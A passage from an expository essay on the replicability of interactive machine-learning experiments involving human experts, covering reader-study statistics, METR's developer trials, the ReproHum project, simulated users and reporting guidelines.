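This may explain why so few interactive experiments involve people. But automatic methods have also won contests where ease of publication did not matter, such as the protein-folding contest that AlphaFold 2 won.

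### A game with artificial ants

In 2019, Holzinger's group published an experiment of the kind he had described as hard to replicate. It used the travelling salesman problem, an NP-hard problem that asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The group solved it with ant colony optimisation, an algorithm based on how ants find short paths to food.

Simulated ants each build a complete tour, one city at a time. Every road between two cities has a weight called its pheromone, after the chemical that real ants leave on the ground. An ant in city $i$ chooses its next city $j$ with probability

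$$p_{ij} = \frac{\tau_{ij}/d_{ij}^2}{\sum_k \tau_{ik}/d_{ik}^2}$$

where $\tau_{ij}$ is the road's pheromone, $d_{ij}$ is its length, and the sum covers all the cities that the ant hasn't visited yet. After each round, the algorithm reduces the pheromone on every road by 2% and adds some to the roads in the best tour. Over many rounds, the ants increasingly use the roads that belong to short tours.

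People took part by playing a computer game called Traveling Snakesman, in which they steered a snake to eat apples as fast as possible. Each apple stood for a city. Whenever the snake went from one apple to the next, the program multiplied the pheromone on the road between those two cities by 5 and ran the ants for another five rounds. The players didn't realise they were influencing an algorithm.

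Suppose an ant can go to an apple 10 units away or one 20 units away, and both roads have the same pheromone. It chooses the farther apple 20% of the time, or 56% if the player has just taken the road to that apple. Multiplying by 2 instead of 5 would raise the figure to only 33%.

Twenty-six students played 95 games on three maps. For each game, the researchers also ran the algorithm without a player. On average, the tours found with a player were shorter than those found without one, by 2.5% on the first map, 1.2% on the second and 2.3% on the third. They were also shorter than the routes the players took themselves.

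This result may be partly luck, because the researchers tried several multipliers before choosing one. They first multiplied the pheromone by 2, which made no significant difference, then tried several other values and settled on 5 because larger values made the tours worse. If they had tried five useless values, each with a 5% risk of looking significant, at least one would have looked significant 23% of the time. The improvement was clear on all three maps, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it, but a multiplier chosen this way will often do less well on new maps.

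The researchers also treated every game as independent in their statistical tests. They analysed 39 games on the first map, so some of the 26 students must have played it more than once. A student who was unusually good at finding routes could have contributed several games, and a student who replayed a map might have remembered it.

The most important omission is a comparison between the players and a simple rule. Earlier research, which the group cites, found that people solving these problems mostly go to the nearest city they haven't visited. A few lines of code can do the same, but nobody ran the ants with such a program in place of the player, so the improvement might not have required a person. In one version, the game also recommended the next apple by choosing the road with the most pheromone, so a player who followed the recommendation was only repeating the algorithm's choice.

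The algorithm was also a weak baseline. In *Towards interactive Machine Learning (iML)*, Holzinger, Plass and colleagues (2016) describe a predecessor of the game in which the user paused the ants and changed the pheromone with a slider. They note that ant algorithms work best when combined with local search, which improves a finished tour by swapping a few of its roads for shorter ones. They also cite a tour of 24,978 Swedish cities, about 72,500 km long, and one of 1,904,711 cities around the world.

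Mathematicians have proved that no tour of those Swedish cities is shorter. A map that a student can clear in a snake game has far fewer cities, and standard software can find the shortest tour for one almost instantly. The players therefore improved a weak method by about 2% on a problem that existing software could already solve.

The game is easier to replicate than Holzinger's argument suggests, because any university could recruit 26 other students. The version without recommendations could even be rerun. Nothing the ants do in that version affects what the player sees, so researchers could record a player's moves and feed them to the algorithm again with a different multiplier. In the version with recommendations, a different multiplier might change the recommended apple and then the player's next move, and the recording would then no longer show what the player would have done.

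### Memory and practice

The first experiment changes the participants, so inviting the same people back doesn't rerun it exactly. In Dong and colleagues' study, the senior radiologist outlined one scan seven times. If a second team had then tested the same software with the same radiologist and scan, they would have found the software almost five times as efficient.

Practice can also make people worse. In an experiment by Acuña and Parada, 28 people could attempt travelling salesman problems as often as they liked and saw the length of each tour. Their tours improved considerably, but after too many attempts the participants made poorer use of roads that belonged to the best tour. The result of such an experiment therefore depends on when the researchers stop it.

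Some researchers exclude repeated readings because a second reading of the same images could reflect memory as well as skill. *Radiologist Self-training* analyses 562 readings of seven sets of test mammograms by 335 Australian radiologists, and includes only each radiologist's first reading of each set.

Researchers can reset an algorithm, unlike a human expert, by restoring the version they saved before training. That version contains no trace of the scans used afterwards.

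### Differences between experts

New participants won't remember the cases, but they may be more or less skilled than the original participants. OBG Management (2008) summarises a study of 123 US radiologists who read 35,895 diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order when a woman has a symptom such as a lump. The radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) ranged from 27% to 100%, with a median of 79%. Their false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 16%, with a median of 4.3%.

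Some of this variation is luck. Each radiologist read about 290 of these mammograms on average, and only a small share would have shown cancer, so one or two misses could change a radiologist's sensitivity a lot. But according to *Radiologists vary in how accurately they interpret diagnostic mammograms*, a US government summary of the same study, radiologists also did better if they worked mainly at an academic medical centre, had more years of experience or focused on breast imaging.

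An experiment at a university hospital might therefore fail to replicate at a small clinic even if neither team made a mistake. The age of the participants could matter too. *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms* describes a study of 24 radiologists in which the more recently trained had two to four times as many false positives as the older ones. A team that recruited mostly younger radiologists could see twice as many false positives as a team that recruited mostly older ones, even with the same software.

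These differences make it risky to compare raw scores across studies. They would matter less for claims about improvement if the software helped all radiologists equally, but only about half of those in the chest X-ray experiment improved.

### Answers that change the next question

In an interactive experiment, two radiologists who disagree about one scan may see different scans next, whereas in an ordinary reader study they would see the same one. In the earlier search for a cut-off among 1,000 scans, a radiologist who calls scan 500 "not suspicious" sees scan 750 next, while one who calls it "suspicious" sees scan 250. The two never see the same scan again, so they finish with different sets of scans as well as different labels.

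The algorithm also affects which data the expert labels. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) tested what happens when one model chooses the examples and another model learns from them. The experiments used three kinds of model on four sets of short texts, such as sentences from film reviews that the models had to classify as positive or negative. The labels had been stored in advance, so human inconsistency could not affect the results.

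Models trained on examples they selected beat models trained on the same number of random examples in 60.9% of comparisons. Models trained on examples selected by a different model beat random selection in only 37.5%. In one test on film reviews, a neural network was 67.2% accurate after training on random sentences, 67.0% after training on sentences it selected, and 65.1% after training on sentences selected by a simpler model.

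The problem did not occur on a second task, finding the names of people and places in text, where examples chosen by another model were consistently better than random ones.

Lowell and colleagues were mainly concerned that labelled data often remain in use long after the model that selected them. Because the choice of data depends on the model, interactive experiments are also hard to repeat. Suppose a team wants to use a modern neural network to repeat a 2016 experiment in which a radiologist labelled scans. The radiologist's labels may still exist, but they are for the scans the 2016 model was least certain about. The new network might select quite different scans, so the team would need a radiologist again.

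### The laboratory and the clinic

Experts may also behave differently because they know they are in an experiment. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had already read at work. The set also included other mammograms and had more abnormal cases than a radiologist would normally see. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, where their results also differed more from one another.

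The radiologists performed worse in the laboratory, even though any memory of the mammograms should have helped them there. They may have been less careful because no patient was waiting for the result, or the unusual number of abnormal cases may have changed what they counted as suspicious. In either case, a laboratory study can underestimate how accurate radiologists are at work and exaggerate how much they differ.

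The Australian study of 335 radiologists may be consistent with this. It found no significant difference between those who read the test mammograms at a workshop and those who read them at their workplace, but both groups were reading test sets. Performance may depend on whether the reading affects a patient, not on where it takes place.

A radiologist who trains a model in a research session might give it worse answers than they would give during clinical work. A second team that collected its labels in a clinic could then get a better model and wrongly credit its own algorithm.

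### A trial that its own authors couldn't repeat

Sometimes the whole population of experts changes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to repeat its own experiment on experienced software developers.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

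METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined. METR (2026) reports these estimates, in which a negative figure means that AI saved time:

| Trial | Developers | Hourly pay | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
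| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks that developers probably benefited more from AI by early 2026 than in the earlier trial, where AI slowed them down. But it considers the speedup in the new trial only very weak evidence of how much more they benefited. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. The new trial's lower pay probably made this worse.

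Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer keeps four of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the measured saving on the remaining six will be only about 8%.

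Other problems arose after the tasks had been assigned. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long the original task took.

Holzinger's explanation, that people are individual, is only part of the reason. METR's main problem was that developers as a group had changed, so fewer were willing to be in the comparison condition. Medicine could face a similar problem, because a hospital whose radiologists have used AI for years may struggle to find any who are willing to work without it and still in practice at it.

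The first result also concerned only the AI tools of February to June 2025, so a different result with later tools wouldn't show that it was wrong.

METR published the data from both trials, so other people can still check its analysis. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the second trial and finds speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. The higher estimates use assumptions chosen to favour AI, so they are best read as a sign of how much the missing tasks and people might matter.

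### How often human evaluations can be repeated

All of these difficulties assume that a second team knows what the first team did. Often it doesn't. The ReproHum project set out to repeat experiments in which people had judged texts written by computer programs, such as summaries. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe how few were left once the team began asking for details:

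| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Found in a search of leading publications | 177 |
| Suitable for repeating | 116 |
| Author replied to the team's email | 45 |
| Author could supply enough information to continue | 20 |
| Every important detail known for at least one experiment | 15 |

Fewer than 5% of the 116 suitable papers contained enough public information for someone to repeat the experiment. In 59 of the 116, the team couldn't tell how many people had taken part. When authors replied but couldn't help, the most common reason was that they had left the university, usually after finishing a degree, and had not kept the files.

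The team selected six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five of them. In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz later reported flaws in every experiment the project had selected. In some cases, the original researchers had loaded the wrong texts for people to judge or excluded participants without a rule for doing so.

Most of these experiments therefore could not be repeated even if individual differences between people had no effect. The researchers could have kept the files and reported the number of participants, so the problem is less inevitable than Holzinger's explanation suggests.

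ReproHum left out experiments that would cost more than $2,000 in payments to participants or needed highly specialised people such as doctors. This supports Holzinger's point about cost, since even a project devoted to repeating human evaluations avoided medical experts. It also means the project provides no direct evidence on whether doctors' judgements replicate.

The project did later repeat many experiments with new people. At first, its teams tried to rerun each original as closely as possible. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, explain that they abandoned this as "ultimately infeasible" and decided that a good evaluation should be robust to small differences in how people carry it out.

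The gap between the original and new scores was measured as a percentage of their average, with a correction for the small number of studies. A result of up to about 10% was rated good, 10% to 30% medium, and anything higher poor. Of the 26 evaluations repeated between 2023 and 2025, 8 were rated good, 13 medium and 5 poor.

A repeated experiment can support the same conclusion even when the scores change. In one experiment, five people rated the readability of questions about children's stories on a scale from 1 to 5. The original group gave the program being tested an average of 4.71, a rival program 4.08 and the reference questions 4.95. A new group of five gave them 3.85, 3.14 and 4.38. The new group rated all three lower but put them in the same order, which was what the researchers had wanted to know.

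In another experiment, two people checked scientific definitions written by three programs for errors. They agreed that 16% of the first program's definitions contained errors, 33% of the second's and 67% of the third's. When a new pair repeated the check, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large differences between the programs disappeared. Language models given the same task produced results closer to the original pair's, which suggests that the new pair may have been unusual.

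This second experiment is closer to what medical experts do because it required knowledge of the subject. It also shows how fragile a result can be when it depends on two people. Across the project, Belz and colleagues found that evaluations with more participants and simpler judgements usually replicated better. Many medical studies have few participants and require difficult judgements.

### Algorithms are hard to copy too

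Holzinger contrasts people with data and algorithms, which can in principle be copied, although researchers often can't get the copies they need. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites a study of text mining in which missing information about the datasets caused 80% of the failures to reproduce a result.

Small undocumented choices can also change the results, even in experiments without human participants. Lowell and colleagues largely followed an earlier team's set-up but initially got very different results. Much of the difference arose because they used different word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.

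Since 2016, many researchers have also switched from running their own models to renting access to a company's. *What Limits Us?* (2026), an analysis of the limitations that researchers report in their own papers, quotes a team that used GPT-4 and warned that its results might be hard to reproduce if the service changed. The developers in METR's first trial mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has already replaced several times, so someone who wanted to rerun the trial would have trouble finding the same models as well as the same developers.

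A model that remains available can still give different answers to the same question, because language models usually generate text partly at random. *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) repeatedly tested four models on 106 multiple-choice questions about brain and spine images. Newer models were more accurate on average but not always more consistent. The researchers warn that a stable average score doesn't guarantee stable individual answers. A model could get 68 of 100 questions right on each of two runs and still switch between right and wrong on as many as 64 of them, which would matter to a patient.

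Researchers can avoid much of this by saving a copy of an open model and fixing its random seed, but they cannot do the same with a radiologist. So Holzinger's contrast still holds for researchers who control their own software, but much less for those who depend on a commercial service.

Even a perfect rerun doesn't show that a result is true. One reason is data leakage, in which information from the test cases gets into the training data, so the model appears more accurate than it would be on new cases. For example, a model might be trained on one scan of a patient and tested on another of the same patient. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting roughly 300 papers. Rerunning the code from such a study would reproduce the inflated accuracy exactly, while a replication with new patients would probably expose it.

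But reruns are useful for finding out why a result occurred. *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, a study with more than 1,400 citations, reported that travelling salesman problems are easy to solve when the distances between cities vary a lot. According to the University of Amsterdam, three of its students tried to repeat the study with the researcher Daan van den Berg and found that the claim was wrong.

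The original researchers had generated random distances and rounded them to whole numbers. When the distances varied a lot, many were so small that they rounded to zero. The algorithm tried short roads first, so it quickly found tours that used these zero-length roads. The students ran the same algorithm on the same distances before and after rounding, and the original effect appeared only with the rounded distances.

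They could be sure that rounding was responsible because they had changed nothing else. Researchers can't isolate a single change this way with a person. If a student played a Traveling Snakesman map with a recommended apple and then again without one, the student would already have seen the map by the second game, so the recommendation wouldn't be the only difference. Another student wouldn't remember the map but might play differently. Researchers can compare the averages of large groups instead, but that takes many more participants and doesn't show what any one of them would have done in the other condition.

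## Study designs that make results with human experts repeatable

A second team can test a claim about radiologists in general only if the original study estimates how much its result would change with different radiologists. For example, the study might find that an algorithm improves accuracy by 3 percentage points on average but helps some radiologists much more than others.

### Sampling readers as well as cases

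In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several experts ("readers") usually judge the same cases with and without an aid. The researchers treat both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations. If $\hat d$ is the average benefit they measure, its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat d) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{N_R} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{N_C} + \frac{\sigma_{RC}^2}{N_R N_C}$$

where $N_R$ is the number of readers and $N_C$ the number of cases. The benefit varies between readers with standard deviation $\sigma_R$ and between cases with standard deviation $\sigma_C$. The interaction term, $\sigma_{RC}$, covers particular readers' reactions to particular cases. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, gives a longer version with seven terms, because patients with and without the disease vary separately.

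The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the study's average is likely to be from the true one. Suppose $\sigma_R$ is 4 points, $\sigma_C$ is 20 and $\sigma_{RC}$ is 40:

| Readers | Cases | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Unlimited | 2.0 |
| 16 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 250 | 1.7 |
| 16 | Unlimited | 1.0 |

If the benefit varies across readers with a standard deviation of 4 points, a study with 4 readers can't get the standard error below 4/√4 = 2 points, however many cases it adds, so a true benefit of 3 points would be hard to tell from zero. With 16 readers, the limit is 1 point. Four readers with 1,000 cases each and 16 readers with 250 each produce the same 4,000 readings, but the larger group gives a more precise estimate.

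Researchers have to estimate these standard deviations from their data, which is difficult for a measure such as the AUC, which has no value for a single case. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz solved this by leaving out one case at a time. If $\hat\theta$ is a reader's AUC on all $N$ cases and $\hat\theta_{(-k)}$ is the AUC without case $k$, the pseudovalue for case $k$ is

$$N\hat\theta - (N-1)\,\hat\theta_{(-k)}$$

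If a reader's AUC is 0.850 on 100 cases and 0.848 without case $k$, the pseudovalue for that case is 1.048, which is above 0.850 because the case raised the reader's AUC. Researchers can analyse the pseudovalues as if they were ordinary scores for single cases. Obuchowski and Rockette instead modelled each reader's AUC directly and allowed the readers' errors to be correlated, since an unusually hard set of cases lowers every reader's AUC.

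In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) explain that the first method is a special case of the second. To plan a larger study, they use data from five radiologists who looked for a tear in the aorta on two kinds of MRI. The larger study would need 170 cases with six readers, or 213 with five, to have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05. With three readers, even 2,000 cases wouldn't be enough.

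If the team wanted to draw conclusions only about its own five readers, 126 cases would be enough. But another hospital couldn't assume its radiologists would get the same result. A study with one reader, such as the test of ASSERT's search results, can't estimate $\sigma_R$. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more. The studies reviewed in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* had a median of six readers, and 69% had fewer than ten.

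Repeating a study with more readers can change its conclusion. Gallas describes VIPER, a study in which new radiologists read mammograms from a trial of 42,760 women. In the trial, one radiologist read each woman's digital mammogram and one read her film mammogram. Digital looked much better for women with dense breasts, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.68 for film. VIPER used images from 716 of these women, with 20 readers in each of its five parts, and found no difference between digital and film. VIPER's laboratory setting and larger share of cancers may also have contributed to the different result.

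VIPER also varied the share of cancers from 11% to 50%. The trade-off between detecting cancers and raising false alarms hardly changed, but readers called back more women when cancer was more common. A second team with a different mix of cases might therefore reproduce the AUC but not the sensitivity or the false-alarm rate.

Sampling works only if the sample resembles the experts the claim is about. Researchers usually recruit whoever agrees to take part, and the formula can't correct for the people who refuse.

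In an interactive learning experiment, each expert also needs to train a separate copy of the model. If 16 radiologists train one model together, the experiment produces one result, and nobody can tell how much another group's model would differ. If each radiologist trains a separate model and all 16 models are tested on the same new cases, the researchers can use the formula with models in place of readers. The variation between models would include chance differences in training as well as differences between experts. To separate the two, some experts could train a second copy from another random seed, though they would have had more practice the second time.

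### Crossover and separate groups

In a crossover study, each reader works both with and without the aid. Studies with separate groups, where each reader works in only one condition, prevent memory from affecting the comparison but need more people because differences in skill between readers no longer cancel out.

Suppose radiologists' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points in each condition, while the benefit of the aid has a standard deviation of 4 points. With unlimited cases, a crossover study of 16 people would have a standard error of 1 point. Two groups of eight would have a standard error of 4 points, and the researchers would need 256 people to bring it down to 1.

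A study with separate groups of readers needs more readers and readings than a crossover study, but the difference is smaller when readers' skills vary less. In their MRI example, Hillis and Schartz calculate that a crossover study would need 8 readers and 2,144 readings, while separate groups would need 20 readers and 2,700 readings.

In a crossover study, readers may remember cases when they read them a second time. One way to handle this is counterbalancing, in which half of the readers start with the aid and half without it. Suppose the true benefit of the aid is 3 points and remembering the cases adds 2 points to any second reading. Readers who use the aid second appear to gain 5 points, those who use it first appear to gain 1, and the average is the correct 3. But counterbalancing alone can't correct for memory that helps one group more than the other. If readers who use the aid first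 also remember its answers, and so gain 4 points instead of 2 on their later unaided reading, the average falls to 2.

The other method is to leave a gap between readings, known as a washout period. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, cite research in which readers recognised images slightly better than chance after gaps of up to a few days, but not after 50 days. They also examined 68 experiments that memory could have affected, and found a median gap of 14 days. Fifteen of these experiments showed at least one condition in the same order to everyone, a weakness shared by Choe and colleagues' test of image search, described earlier.

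There is still no standard gap between reading sessions. *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* used a one-week gap to compare monitors. *Bringing light to the reading room* waited more than six months to compare a bright room with a dim one. That wait should remove most memory of the images, but all four radiologists read in the bright room first, so any change in their skill or habits over those months would look like an effect of the lighting. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* notes that readers' diagnostic criteria can drift during a long gap.

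A waiting period is less useful in interactive learning because it doesn't undo practice with the software. Experts could practise until their speed levels off, then train the two models on different sets of scans in a counterbalanced order. If the study is about how people learn to use the software, a separate group of experts for each model is safer.

### What a recording can answer

Researchers can also record what each expert did and share the records. In *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) published the data from Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment as Collab-CXR. For each reading, the dataset gives the radiologist's probability for each of up to 104 findings, the algorithm's predictions and the time taken. It also records clicks, zooming and changes to the probability sliders.

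In one part of an experiment by Moehring and colleagues, radiologists read the same 60 cases four times, at least two weeks apart. The researchers report that the radiologists' answers moved towards the algorithm's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. Two weeks therefore seems long enough to stop earlier predictions from influencing later readings of routine chest X-rays, though radiologists might remember a very unusual scan for longer.

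Other researchers can use the dataset to answer new questions. Patel, in *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, analysed 40,285 decisions from it and found that access to AI raised the odds of recommending treatment or follow-up, compared with access to the clinical history alone. Because the dataset records the order of the readings, researchers could also test whether radiologists became less accurate as a session went on.

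A developer with a new algorithm could run it on the same X-rays and average its predictions with the radiologists' unaided ones. But the data can't show how radiologists would react to the new algorithm's predictions, because every assisted reading used CheXpert, a model that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 X-rays.

In interactive training, a new algorithm may select scans that nobody has labelled. Researchers can prevent this by having several experts label every scan in the pool. With five experts and 1,000 scans, this would take 5,000 labels. Anyone could then test any rule for choosing scans, using each expert's recorded answers separately.

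Experts' stored answers can be reused with a new model only when the answers don't depend on the model. A label marking a scan as suspicious can be reused. An expert's corrections to a tumour outline apply only to the outline the expert saw, and a new model will draw a different one.

When researchers publish only averages, others have much less data to work with. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tried to reconstruct Rel-A.I., a study in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The original researchers had published their questions and average results, but not each person's choices or which expression of confidence accompanied which question. Wang and Hu therefore had to reconstruct those pairings and couldn't measure how consistently each person behaved.

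### Simulated experts

A simulated expert can answer queries that nobody anticipated, and other teams can rerun it. The simplest kind is a program that returns a stored label whenever the algorithm requests one, as in Lüth and colleagues' experiments.

Such a program usually makes no mistakes, because its answers are taken from the same labels that serve as the reference standard. In the earlier search for a cut-off among 1,000 scans, using the program would leave no scans misclassified, whereas using a radiologist with a 5% chance of error on every query would leave about 25 misclassified on average. The simulation would therefore make the method look more reliable than it is. It also favours algorithms that require long runs of difficult labels, because the program is not affected by fatigue.

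Adding random errors to a simulated expert's labels makes the simulation only a little more realistic, because real experts make more mistakes on ambiguous cases. A better simulation would replay one expert's stored labels, including the mistakes, and score the model against an independent reference, such as biopsy results.

Language models can play a more flexible role by holding a conversation or giving feedback in words. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people act as customers who needed an AI agent's help with flights or shopping orders. They also had 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks. On an index from 0 to 100 that measured similarity to people's behaviour, ratings and results, the best model scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with other groups of people.

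The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to provide all the details at once and complained less than people did when something went wrong. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from customers simulated by GPT-4o. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Similarly, an algorithm that learns from a radiologist could look better than it is if it is tested with a simulated radiologist who always gives complete and patient corrections.

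Telling the model to act like a person isn't enough to make the simulation more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on the differences they had found, some behaviours became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small test. Better models weren't reliably better simulators, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Naous and colleagues that also found better assistants don't make better simulated users.

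Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator also matters. The same agent's success rate on shopping tasks was 67.0% with one model as the customer and 75.9% with another. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. The average success rates were fairly close, at 50% with the simulator and 45.2% with people in the United States, but the differences were larger at some difficulty levels. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded with 39.0% of people.

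Some of that difference is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. A task that failed five times through bad luck would do better on a sixth attempt even with the same simulator. Chance is less likely to explain the differences between groups of people. The typical gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. One simulated user can't represent both groups equally well, and one simulated radiologist may not equally represent radiologists from different schools of training.

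Wang and Hu tested whether models could predict the results of the Rel-A.I. study. In their main comparison, the reliance rates predicted by the most accurate model were off by 22.5 points on average. Its predictions of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no difference would have been off by 4.6. Wang and Hu used fairly small and old open models. Current ones might do better, but testing this would require human results.

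None of these three studies simulated medical experts. For medical images, researchers sometimes use a "model observer", a program that stands in for a human reader. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) describes how a team planned a study to check one against people. The team calculated that a study with four readers would need at least 640 cases for each type of test, or 160 per reader. A simulated expert therefore reduces the number of human readings only if researchers can use it many times after checking it.

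Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulations to compare many systems, then having people test a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the systems' ranking stays the same. This seems sensible for interactive learning too. A team could use simulated experts to discard 20 weak methods for choosing scans, then pay radiologists to test the remaining two.

### Registration and reporting rules

Registration means depositing a dated plan before collecting the data. The plan shows which choices the researchers made before they saw the results, though it doesn't make people behave more consistently. In the ant colony game, for example, a registered plan would have shown whether the researchers chose the multiplier in advance or after several others had failed.

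A study plan has to be detailed enough for someone else to check. *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* describes a protocol that increased the number of patients from 80 to 120, for a stated power of more than 90%. The protocol didn't include the assumptions behind this figure, so nobody could reproduce the calculation. The final comparison had only 29 cases in the smaller of its two categories, and the estimates for that category were imprecise.

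Reporting rules specify what a paper has to contain. CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials, dates from 1996. Its AI extension, CONSORT-AI, appeared in 2020 in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* and covers details such as the algorithm's version and how people interacted with it. DECIDE-AI covers early, small-scale evaluations of decision-support systems in real clinical use, and STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy.

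Authors follow many of these rules without naming them. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 trials and found that the typical trial met 90% of the CONSORT-AI requirements, although only 10 said they had used the checklist. But authors often omitted items such as the algorithm's version, access to the system or its code, and a reference to the study protocol. A second team needs these items most, so a trial can meet 90% of the requirements and still be impossible to repeat.

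*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found larger gaps in trials of newer systems. Only 33.8% of the reports fully described how people interacted with the AI, 41.9% met the requirement on data sharing, and none fully described how the researchers had handled poor-quality input. Haygood and colleagues found similar problems in older reader studies, where more than half of the 68 experiments they examined left out at least one basic detail: the order of the conditions, the order of the images, or the time between readings.

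Journals could enforce the rules, but only 3 of the 52 journals that published the 65 trials explicitly endorsed or required CONSORT-AI. Even full compliance might not be enough to make interactive learning experiments repeatable, because a checklist for trials of finished systems doesn't necessarily require reporting every query, answer and model version from training.

### A minimum specification

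A team that wants others to be able to repeat its interactive learning experiment should do at least the following:

1. Register the claim, the type of expert it concerns, the main measure, the rules for excluding data and the point at which training stops. Choose the algorithm's settings on data that play no part in the final test.
2. Use a pilot study to estimate how much results vary between experts, and recruit enough experts for the precision required. Report how the team found them, their experience, and how many refused or dropped out.
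3. Have each expert train a separate copy of the same saved model, and publish the code, the starting model and the random seeds.
4. Compare the interactive method with the same amount of expert time spent labelling randomly chosen cases. To test whether expertise matters, also have non-experts or a simple program answer the algorithm's queries.
5. Fix the instructions, practice, session length and breaks. In a crossover study, counterbalance the order and report the gap.
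6. Record every query, what the expert saw on the screen, the answer, the time taken and the version of the model that asked. Share as much of this as patient privacy allows.
7. Test every finished model on the same new cases, with a reference standard that doesn't come from the participating experts.
8. Publish each expert's result and the estimated variances, which Hillis and Schartz say researchers rarely do, and state how close a second team's result should be.

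If a study reports the standard error across its experts, another team can test whether its own result agrees. Suppose 16 radiologists improve a model by 3 points on average, with a standard error of 1 point. If a second team recruits 16 similar radiologists and gets the same standard error, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 points. About 95% of the time, the second average should fall within 2.8 points of the first. A result of 1 point would be consistent with the original study, while a result of −2 would suggest that something other than the choice of people had changed.

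This specification is demanding but feasible for some research groups. If 16 radiologists each labelled 200 scans under each of two conditions, at two minutes per scan, they would need about 213 hours in total, plus practice time.
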